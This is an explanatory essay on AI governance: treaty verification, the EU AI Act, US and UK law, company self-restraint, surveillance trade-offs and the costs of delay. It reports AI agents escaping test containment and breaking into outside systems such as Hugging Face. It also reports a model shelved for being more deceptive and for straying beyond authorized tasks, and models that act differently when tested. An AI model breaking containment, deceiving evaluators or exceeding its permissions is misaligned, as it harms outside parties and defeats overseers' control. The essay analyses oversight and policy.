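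Companies under a research cap have easier ways to cheat, such as splitting into several firms, each with its own allowance, or recording research as customer service. An auditor could estimate research compute by subtracting customer use from the total, but this fails if the company exaggerates customer use. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not withstand companies determined to cheat. With additional measures, they think they could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported using 20 percent for capability research might be using 26 percent, nearly a third more than it declared.

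### Separating safety research from capability research

A slowdown is meant to give safety researchers time, but they also need compute, and their results can make models more capable, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. An inspector reviewing the first experiments with that technique would have had trouble telling whether they were safety research or capabilities research.

Under the draft treaty, permitted training would have to use approved methods, with exceptions for specialized systems such as self-driving cars. AI Frontiers would allow training that makes models harder to manipulate, as long as their general abilities don't improve much. That is a better test than researchers' stated intentions, because inspectors can measure a model's abilities before and after training. But it would block some valuable safety work, since a model that learns to check its own reasoning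 may become both more reliable and more capable.

The larger allowance for companies that show they can manage the risk gives them a financial reason to invest in safety, but also to exaggerate what they have achieved. Regulators would need enough expertise to recognize exaggerated claims, and most people with that expertise work for the companies.

### What nuclear inspectors can count

AI Frontiers takes its most encouraging example from nuclear arms control. For more than two decades, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and counted warheads. New START, the last treaty to allow this, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, which inspectors could count directly. An inspector could choose a missile, count its warheads and compare the number with the declaration.

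Inspectors could count AI chips in much the same way and check their total against manufacturers' sales records. But the count would only show how much training a country could do, not whether it had done a forbidden run, because a chip used for one looks the same as a chip used to answer customers' questions.

The safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are a closer parallel, and *Article VII* draws the comparison. The agency inspects civilian nuclear facilities so that countries can keep using nuclear material for peaceful purposes, just as chip inspectors would let data centres keep running. But nuclear inspectors have an easier job. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a country would need for a bomb, while the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls every year. Uranium enrichment also leaves particles that inspectors can find by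 wiping surfaces with a cloth, whereas training leaves a file that the violator can copy and move to another country.

AI inspectors would also have less time than nuclear inspectors. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and first admitted American inspectors to its missile bases in 1988. Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. A country needs years to build a much larger nuclear arsenal, so a short interruption in warhead inspections may do little harm. But pre-training a frontier model takes weeks or months, so a developer could finish a forbidden run before the inspectors returned.

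## Regulating AI within a country

A government can demand records from AI companies on its own territory, test their models and fine anyone who refuses. It doesn't need a rival state's consent to do this, whereas treaty inspectors can enter a data centre only if the government there lets them in. But a national regulator has little power over developers and users abroad, or over models that people have already downloaded.

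### Where a rule can act

Each kind of rule aims at a different link of the fragile-world argument.

| Where the rule acts | Example | Link it would break | Whom it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A licence for runs above a compute limit | AI makes the method cheaper | Developers abroad, and anyone who trains below the limit |
| Internal use | Containment tests before a company's own agents run a new model | AI discovers the method, or escapes and becomes the attacker | Laboratories abroad, and companies that hide what they run |
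| Release | Safety tests before sale, or a ban on publishing dangerous weights | The AI reaches many people | Publishers abroad, and people who already have the weights |
| Users | Identity checks and criminal penalties | Somebody attacks | People who run a model privately or do not fear punishment |
| Physical bottlenecks | Screening of DNA orders | The method becomes cheap | States with their own laboratories, people who can print DNA, and all hackers |

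Only rules on training can keep a dangerous ability from existing at all, and they are easier to enforce because large clusters of chips are hard to hide. But these rules also block a model's harmless uses, and a limit on compute covers fewer dangerous models as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train them.

Rules on release reduce the number of people able to attack, while rules on users reduce the chance that each of them tries. With the invented figures used earlier, 100,000 capable people produce a 63 percent yearly chance of at least one attempt. If a release rule limits access to 10,000 of them, that yearly chance falls to about 10 percent. If the threat of prison instead halves each person's chance of attacking, the yearly chance falls only to 39 percent. Threats are also least effective against the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

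DNA screening still works after a model's weights are on the internet, because an attacker has to buy the material from a supplier. A US framework published in 2024 required federally funded researchers to use only suppliers that screen their orders, but it didn't cover privately funded buyers. Governments can also restrict the data centres that AI needs. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* reports that New York's governor issued a one-year moratorium on data centre permits in 2026, though a developer can build in another state.

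### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act applies in all 27 member states and to foreign companies that sell there. It has a separate chapter on *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many different tasks and are built into other companies' products. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of such a model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

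None of that would stop a poisoner, so the duties that matter here are the ones that apply only to models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Commission's examples, quoted in Fortune (2026), include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the law covers both misuse and misalignment. Providers of these models must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity.

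The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the compliance guide *EU AI Act* also gives. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100 chips would pass this threshold in a little over two days. But DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, the two open-weight models that MIRI's draft treaty would have banned, took only about half that many operations to train. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its abilities warrant it, but officials first have to find out what the model can do.

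The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers. The office can first demand documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the source code. It can then call for corrective measures. If a company offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding instead of pursuing the case further. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), so the fixed sum sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph estimates that Alphabet's maximum would exceed €9 billion.

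Lawyers disagree about whether the European Commission can take a model off the market. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told MLex (2026) that it cannot, and that the most it can do is impose a fine. Yet the European Commission's *Article 93* allows it to "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These positions are close, because the Commission has to act through the provider, and its main recourse if the provider refuses is a fine. A fine is probably enough to make a company with European customers comply, but it would do little about an anonymous group that posts weights online. Scannell adds that a market restriction might not matter if people could still get the model on the internet.

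The AI Office moved quickly at first. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex counted more than 30 companies worldwide that received requests. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

OpenAI and Anthropic then got closer attention because their agents had broken into outside systems during tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and demanded more, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes Euronews reporting. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's first requests covered whether companies run their models in environments the models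 cannot break out of. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

### Does the law cover a model that escapes from a test?

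The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. The exemption lets scientists experiment without filing paperwork on every prototype. It may also put the most alarming incidents of 2026 outside the Commission's authority, because they happened during tests.

Scannell thinks the exemption plainly applies. He tells Bot Mutiny that the law "never envisaged" agents that escape during testing, and that it would be a stretch to treat an escape as putting a model into service. An unnamed Commission official replies that the office will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. However, biosafety rules govern the laboratory before anything leaks, while on the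 official's reading the AI Act would start to apply only after an escape.

The European Commission also argues that a company's internal use of a model may count as placing it on the market. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), published by the Commission, makes an exception for a company that builds a model into a system for its own use, but only if the use is purely internal and not essential to a product or service for others, the use does not affect people's rights, and the model does not have systemic risk. A frontier model would normally have systemic risk and so would not qualify. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, also argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally.

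Even so, a security test looks much more like the testing the exemption protects than like deployment. The Commission's case may be stronger for the roughly 5 percent of OpenAI's agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model was already publicly available. The exemption also does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had meant to keep its agents away from the real world.

The Commission told MLex that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this did not give companies enough legal certainty, and that the Act would need updating if the broad reading of the exemption prevailed. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the law cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Updating the Act would be more dependable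 than relying on a court to accept the Commission's reading, because an amendment could require companies to contain and monitor powerful models during testing, before anyone has been harmed.

### The United States

American states have gone further than the federal government in setting binding rules for frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and may not retaliate against employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

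SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But the law mainly requires disclosure and does not give the state power to stop a model. Its definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, so a developer might not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the EU's maximum for a company with revenue of $30 billion would be $900 million.

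New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

Federal politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. Republicans tried again to preempt state laws that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding one would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

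More recent bills offer federal rules in exchange. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a thousandfold before the ban on state laws expired.

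The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, led members of Congress to propose stronger AI regulation. Two days after the disclosure, House members unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill on audits and transparency reports, was introduced the same day (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A federal power to block models would reduce catastrophic risk more than the state laws it replaced, if the government used it. These are still proposals, and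 Trump has said he opposes "robust regulation".

Older laws fill part of the gap. Bot Mutiny reports that the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. A hacking law has no threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies whether or not the model was on sale. But it usually requires that somebody knowingly broke in, which is hard to show when no human ordered the attack.

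All of these laws work best on established companies. Congress could bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contracts, as the House chairmen who investigated them recommend, but that would not stop ransomware gangs from using the models.

### Britain waits for an agreement

Britain's AISI is one of the world's most capable government testing bodies, but no dedicated AI law supports its work. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles to come first, through the proposed Manchester Compact. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

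This order is defensible because the leading American developers could withhold a product from Britain more easily than from the whole EU, and a British bill might soon conflict with whatever other countries agree on. However, Britain does not need foreign consent to require companies operating there to report incidents or give AISI access to their models. Waiting leaves AISI dependent on the goodwill of the companies it tests, at least until the G20 takes up the compact in 2027.

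### What companies decide for themselves

Because there are so few binding rules, companies still make the most important decisions about frontier models. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but then shelved it. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, explained that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks.

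OpenAI gave up a planned product launch despite fierce competition, which is good evidence that a company's own rules can stop a release. It acted before any regulator could have finished an investigation. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers did not wait long. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself. It could lower the standard next time, and its decision did not bind a rival with a similar model.

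A company's staff and agents can still use a model that the company decides not to release. Axios reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. A rule on release would allow the companies to keep running those models, and it would have allowed the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Rules that apply only when a model is released may make this problem worse. If a company has to pass expensive tests before it sells a model but not before it uses one internally, it has a reason to keep its strongest models inside and let them write code and design their successors. The public would learn less about what the best models can do. A rule on internal use would have to apply as soon as a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. It could require the company to test its containment and secure the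 weights before thousands of agents start work, and to keep its monitoring switched on while they run. Regulators would have trouble seeing violations from outside, so they would depend heavily on inspectors and whistleblowers.

### Can governments do this well?

Leahy doubts that governments can act quickly and well, but not that they have the legal power to act. He told the Future of Life Institute podcast that he did not expect any single law to fix the problem, because in his view government works mostly through personal contacts, favours and backroom deals. He wanted governments to begin by paying for research, and suggested that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put $10 billion into alignment. He expected most government grants to be wasted, but thought that was still better than the existing lack of funding.

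Carlsmith calls himself "comparatively optimistic" about domestic regulation, though he is still fairly pessimistic in absolute terms. He is more optimistic because of the kind of task involved, which is holding private companies to safety standards when they take risks with everyone's lives. He thinks these companies should have to produce a *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is safe, at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. Companies could not legally proceed until a neutral third party certified that they had met clear standards. He accepts that governments may overregulate some industries, but argues that the possibility of human extinction makes AI unusual.

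Certifying AI would be harder than certifying aircraft. Aircraft inspectors can draw on decades of crash investigations and know how to tell whether a wing is sound. Nobody yet knows what evidence would show that a superintelligence was safe, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A certifier would have to either refuse almost every system or trust the developer's own account.

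Europe's first months of enforcement give each of them some support. The AI Office questioned the industry within three weeks of gaining its powers, and OpenAI and Anthropic replied to its demands. But if formal investigations open in December, they will come about five months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. On the current trend, the length of tasks that models can complete grows about 2.6-fold in that time. The Commission's record with large online platforms suggests fines will take much longer. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining similar powers, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. He also describes the unit that oversees the most powerful models as small, and cites a recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

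Leahy's doubts apply more to some rules than others. An official does not need to understand neural networks to check that a DNA supplier screens its orders, or that a company reported an incident on time or did not fire a whistleblower. Deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough to run takes expertise that few governments have, and a wrong approval could be worse than none if it gave everyone false confidence. Governments can start with the simpler rules while they hire people for the harder ones.

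Carlsmith sees domestic regulation as limited, even under a very competent government, because some other country may show less restraint. The threat of foreign competition also weakens the political case for strict rules at home.

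## What restriction costs in freedom, power and benefits

To prevent every dangerous use of AI, a government would have to know a great deal about what people do with their computers, and whoever controlled that government could abuse the knowledge. Bostrom encountered the most general form of this problem when he asked how to make a vulnerable world safe.

### Four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world

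Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, greatly strengthening preventive policing, and greatly strengthening global governance.

He thinks a halt to all research is unrealistic, but favours holding back especially dangerous lines of work. One example is laser isotope separation, a way to enrich uranium with less energy and a smaller factory. It might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but it would make bombs easier to build in secret. Delay gives people time to prepare defences, but doesn't solve the problem if the defence is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if no adequate defence is possible.

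Changing motives could help when only a few actors matter. Two nuclear powers that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do would have little reason to fear a surprise attack. Changing motives does far less against a weapon that any individual could use, because a single remaining attacker might be enough. It is also weak against slow, collective harm. Suppose that civilization collapses if half of humanity takes some harmful shortcut, and that half of humanity would take it to save 1 percent of their income. Making people twice as altruistic, so that it took a saving of 2 percent to tempt them, would prevent disaster only if the shortcut saved between 1 and 2 percent.

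That leaves policing, which deals with individuals, and governance, which deals with states that have reasons to attack each other or ignore shared dangers. Some threats require both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else.

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon", using deliberately Orwellian names, to show what extreme policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to the cloud. AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and may question the wearer or send police or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and AI monitor the officers for abuse.

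He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He adds that savings on police, courts and prisons might exceed the cost.

The price doesn't include the burden on innocent people. Suppose that one person in a million, or 8,000 people, is planning mass murder, and that the software wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000 each year. It would flag about eight million innocent people a year, or 1,000 for every plotter. An officer would review each case before any arrest, but officers make mistakes too. Bostrom thinks that if easy nuclear weapons had already destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To achieve even that ratio, the system could wrongly pick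 out only one innocent person in 10,000.

Bostrom concludes that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not recommend building the panopticon, all things considered. He says little about the opposing arguments because they are well known, and warns readers not to conclude that he finds them weak.

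He does list the main dangers. Surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down anyone who lives differently. People who believed everything they said was on the record might become bland and conventional. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology captured it, no other country would be left to show that something better was possible.

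Timing makes the choice harder because a reliable surveillance system would take years to build, while a blogger might explain how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon only days after its publication. A government could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but this would create what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a later government could switch on and use for oppression. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve its operation and showing each official only the information they legitimately need. He also thinks a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

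### A global state as a source of catastrophe

Liberal critics reply that a state powerful enough to run the panopticon could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Governments have carried out many of history's worst mass killings and caused many of its famines, often within their own borders. A global state would have to stay in power, which would give it reasons to crush dissent, find scapegoats and suppress inventions that might strengthen its opponents. It would also want dangerous technologies for itself, including a nuclear arsenal and an AI system that watches everyone.

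A government with the power to solve a problem may still not solve it. Economists have long criticized farm subsidies, but most countries pay them because a small group benefits greatly and everyone else barely notices the cost. A world government could spread the cost of such favours over billions of people. Critics of restriction would rather rely on unrestricted research to produce protective technologies, such as cheap vaccines and better masks.

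Bostrom's defenders answer that his case for mass surveillance mainly concerns Type-1 vulnerabilities, which would not include a technology that masks and vaccines were sure to stop in time. This is fair, but the dispute then becomes whether any Type-1 vulnerability exists, which nobody knows. Readers also have some excuse for thinking Bostrom recommends more than he does, because the summary of his paper states that a general ability to cope with such inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

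The critics' best point still holds after the correction, because it concerns whether surveillance would reduce the total risk. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a devastating weapon of this kind will appear this century, and that a global surveillance state would stop four out of five such disasters, preventing 8 percentage points of risk. If the state had more than an 8 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, and that were as bad as the disaster, the world would be safer without it. Nobody can estimate these numbers well, but 8 percent looks low for the chance of tyranny, given the history of governments with far weaker tools.

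### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen calls the panopticon an extreme solution and suspects that there are others. But he thinks people dismiss surveillance too quickly, and asks whether anyone could design a system that increased liberty. He calls this *provably beneficial surveillance*. Such a system would have to detect and suppress catastrophic threats while protecting privacy, personal freedom and most scientific research. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, based on mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

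Nielsen offers surveillance as an alternative to research on provably safe AI, which he thinks works only if everyone who builds superintelligence is well-meaning. Surveillance can stop people who are not. It also tends toward monopoly more than computing does, so one well-designed system might be enough.

Nielsen thinks such a system might be possible because Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most of its targets, yet it has done relatively little harm to individuals. He is surprised by this and does not propose technology companies as a model. The comparison is weak evidence about governments, because Apple can't imprison anyone. His better argument is that designers have barely tried to build such a system. Most surveillance systems have little outside oversight, rarely divide the work among people with different motives, and face no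 effective competition.

Nielsen has not worked out a design, but Barak describes one possible part in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*. AI companies could let only AI monitors read customers' conversations, under precise rules about what the monitors may report and how long they may keep data. Unlike a human officer, an AI monitor can have its memory erased. But Barak worries that AI systems working for a government would not leak, resign or blow the whistle if an official told them to pursue political opponents. Officials who refuse orders have been an important check on governments, and an AI surveillance system could operate without such officials.

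### Who gains power from a slowdown

A slowdown in AI development needs far less control than the panopticon, but it can still concentrate power. Carlsmith worries most about cases where countries merge their AI development into one project, or where one state gains military dominance and uses it to hold everyone else back.

He is less worried about ordinary regulation, since an aviation authority can certify aircraft without building any. Rival states would find it much harder to keep regulation separate from development. International approval of new models raises the same trade-secret problem as inspecting whole labs. The governments could share their secrets, stop all development, or let one side impose the rules on the other. Sharing gives up the leader's advantage, and imposing the rules concentrates power.

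A pause could also benefit today's leading AI companies by protecting them from newcomers. Barak compares it to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entrenched the countries that had already tested nuclear weapons. If a pause stopped new models but let companies keep selling old ones, they might compete even harder for customers while it lasted. Barak also fears a world where only a "chosen few" can use the best models. He thinks a model reliable enough for national security work or for training its own successor should be reliable enough to offer to the public with strong monitoring. He underrates the difference between a few vetted users and a billion strangers, some of whom will look for ways around the monitoring. But he is right that secret uses can fail without outsiders noticing.

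These costs depend on how the restrictions are designed. Barak was pleasantly surprised that the slowdown in *AI 2040* would include publishing research and spreading AI widely. Unrestricted development can also concentrate power if one company or country pulls far ahead. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, making it transparent and setting expiry dates for its powers.

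He also warns that a slowdown could help authoritarian states catch up with democracies, and criticizes safety advocates who deny this is a real drawback. Using an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, he calculates that a developer with 10 percent of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1 percent in about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a widespread pause, so these figures are more worrying for a country that pauses alone.

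### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

If a state does not slow down, or keeps its lead despite a slowdown, rivals may fear that it will use AI to dominate them and may attack before it can. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. They are not sure that AI could give any country such an advantage, but a rival might start a war over the possibility alone.

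Partial reassurance can be enough to stop the rival from attacking. Suppose it would rather fight now than accept more than a 20 percent chance of losing its independence. It thinks there is a 50 percent chance that decisive AI power is possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and an 80 percent chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. The combined chance is 24 percent, so the rival attacks. If American promises reduce the last estimate to 50 percent, the combined chance falls to 15 percent and the rival holds back.

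Promises are hard to believe, however. Patell and Guest point out that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might be trivial once AI had made it far richer and stronger. American leaders and their aims could also change. Spending money to show good intentions would prove little, because an aggressive government would gladly spend as much to avoid being attacked before it was ready to strike.

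The proposals they consider feasible in the near term are modest:

- American officials could keep up regular diplomacy with rivals.
- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave.
- Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, and tighten the rules on covert action.

A more speculative option is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. This is more convincing than a speech because it puts something valuable at risk, but a dominant United States might recapture the chips by force or no longer need them. Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. They concede that none of this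 would fully reassure a rival that was certain both that the United States would gain decisive power and that it wanted to use it.

The approach can reduce the danger of war between states, but it does nothing to prevent misuse by individuals. It also still requires inspection, because a rival that wanted to be sure American AI could not threaten it would have to check the models it knew about and rule out secret data centres.

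### The price of waiting

Slower AI development could delay cures for cancer, Alzheimer's disease and infections, as well as economic growth. About 60 million people die each year, and a safe superintelligence might have helped some of them live much longer. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis in which Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today and finds that they would generally benefit from a delay of at most a few years.

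The reasoning works even if superintelligence would be extremely dangerous at first, because the value of waiting depends on how quickly the danger falls. Let d be the chance of dying from other causes during a year of waiting, and let r be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if developers build it at the end of that year. Another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the danger from AI by more than d × (1 − r).

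Suppose the danger starts at 20 percent and falls to 15, 12, 10.5 and then 10 percent over four years of safety research. These figures are invented, but the yearly losses in the table come from Bostrom and Carlsmith.

| What people lose by waiting | Yearly loss | Fall in AI risk needed to justify a year | Worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their lives, using Bostrom's estimate | 2.5% | About 2.2 percentage points | 2 years |
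| Their lives, using Carlsmith's estimate | 0.75% | About 0.7 points | 3 years |
| Humanity's future, through a catastrophe unrelated to AI | 0.1% | About 0.09 points | At least 4 years |

Carlsmith gives great weight to future generations, so the last row matters most to him. He thinks a delay of at least a few years would probably be worthwhile if governments could carry it out well. But he criticizes advocates who would wait for near-certainty, because every year of waiting has its own risks.

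The model assumes that a safe superintelligence would end all the other dangers. Anyone who accepts the fragile-world argument has reason to doubt this, since an obedient superintelligence might help somebody discover a recipe for ruin. This doubt strengthens the case for waiting. But if existing AI is already making biological attacks easier, each year of waiting may be more dangerous than the last. How much people lose by waiting also depends on what governments restrict. Hospitals could keep using specialized medical AI while developers held back more general systems, though Carlsmith doubts that specialized tools could provide all the benefits.

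A long halt also creates the overhang described earlier. If training costs kept falling at the estimated rate of 3.5-fold a year, a developer could buy about 43 times as much training for the same money after three years. Even if costs fell at half that pace on a logarithmic scale, the developer could buy about 6.5 times as much. If the halt ended suddenly, people might face several years' worth of new AI abilities at once, from more companies than before, since laggards would have had time to catch up. A longer halt would delay this jump but make it larger.

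The danger comes mainly from lifting the limits suddenly. Governments could instead raise them in steps and check the models at each step, as Carlsmith prefers. The adjustable controls that felipecalerof proposes would serve the same purpose. Either plan could still fail if a new government abandoned the agreement.

### Watching data centres or watching everyone

The loss of freedom depends heavily on how far dangerous capabilities have already spread.

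| What a dangerous use requires | Whom governments must watch | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 100,000 chips | Owners of a few very large sites | Chip counts, electricity use and records of jobs |
| A model on a company's servers | The company's customers | Requests to the model |
| Training on a few dozen chips | Owners of many small clusters | Activity in ordinary offices and laboratories |
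| A downloaded model on a private machine | Anyone with suitable hardware | What people do on their own computers |

Inspectors at a large data centre can learn a lot without reading anyone's messages, and most people would never meet an inspector. Enforcement in the bottom row would come close to the panopticon, because a government would have to look inside private homes or control what computers can do.

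Better algorithms let more organizations train a given model, which leaves regulators with more of them to monitor. If the number of operations needed for that model kept falling threefold a year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 15 in eight years. If ten organizations own enough chips today, and that number triples each year as the requirement falls, there would be about 66,000 owners to monitor by then. If monitors wrongly accused 1 percent of owners each year, false accusations would rise from one every ten years to more than 650 a year.

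Governments could instead try to stop algorithms from improving, but Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to find every secret research project would be much more frightening than monitoring chips. He expects that limits on compute could hold for at least a few years without such surveillance, but he is much more doubtful that they could hold for decades.

This gives people who value liberty a reason to support some early restrictions. Barnett wants governments to track chips while they still have few owners. If that prevented a dangerous model from spreading, nobody would need to search private computers for it later. But the same people have reason to fear that officials would extend the monitoring as the number of chips needed to build such a model fell. A system built for a few data centres could grow into much more intrusive surveillance that nobody had chosen.

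Even after a capability has spread, governments can have DNA orders screened instead of monitoring every biologist. Bostrom suggests going further and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. Cyberattacks have no such easy checkpoint, because an attacker may need only a computer, an internet connection and an already downloaded model.
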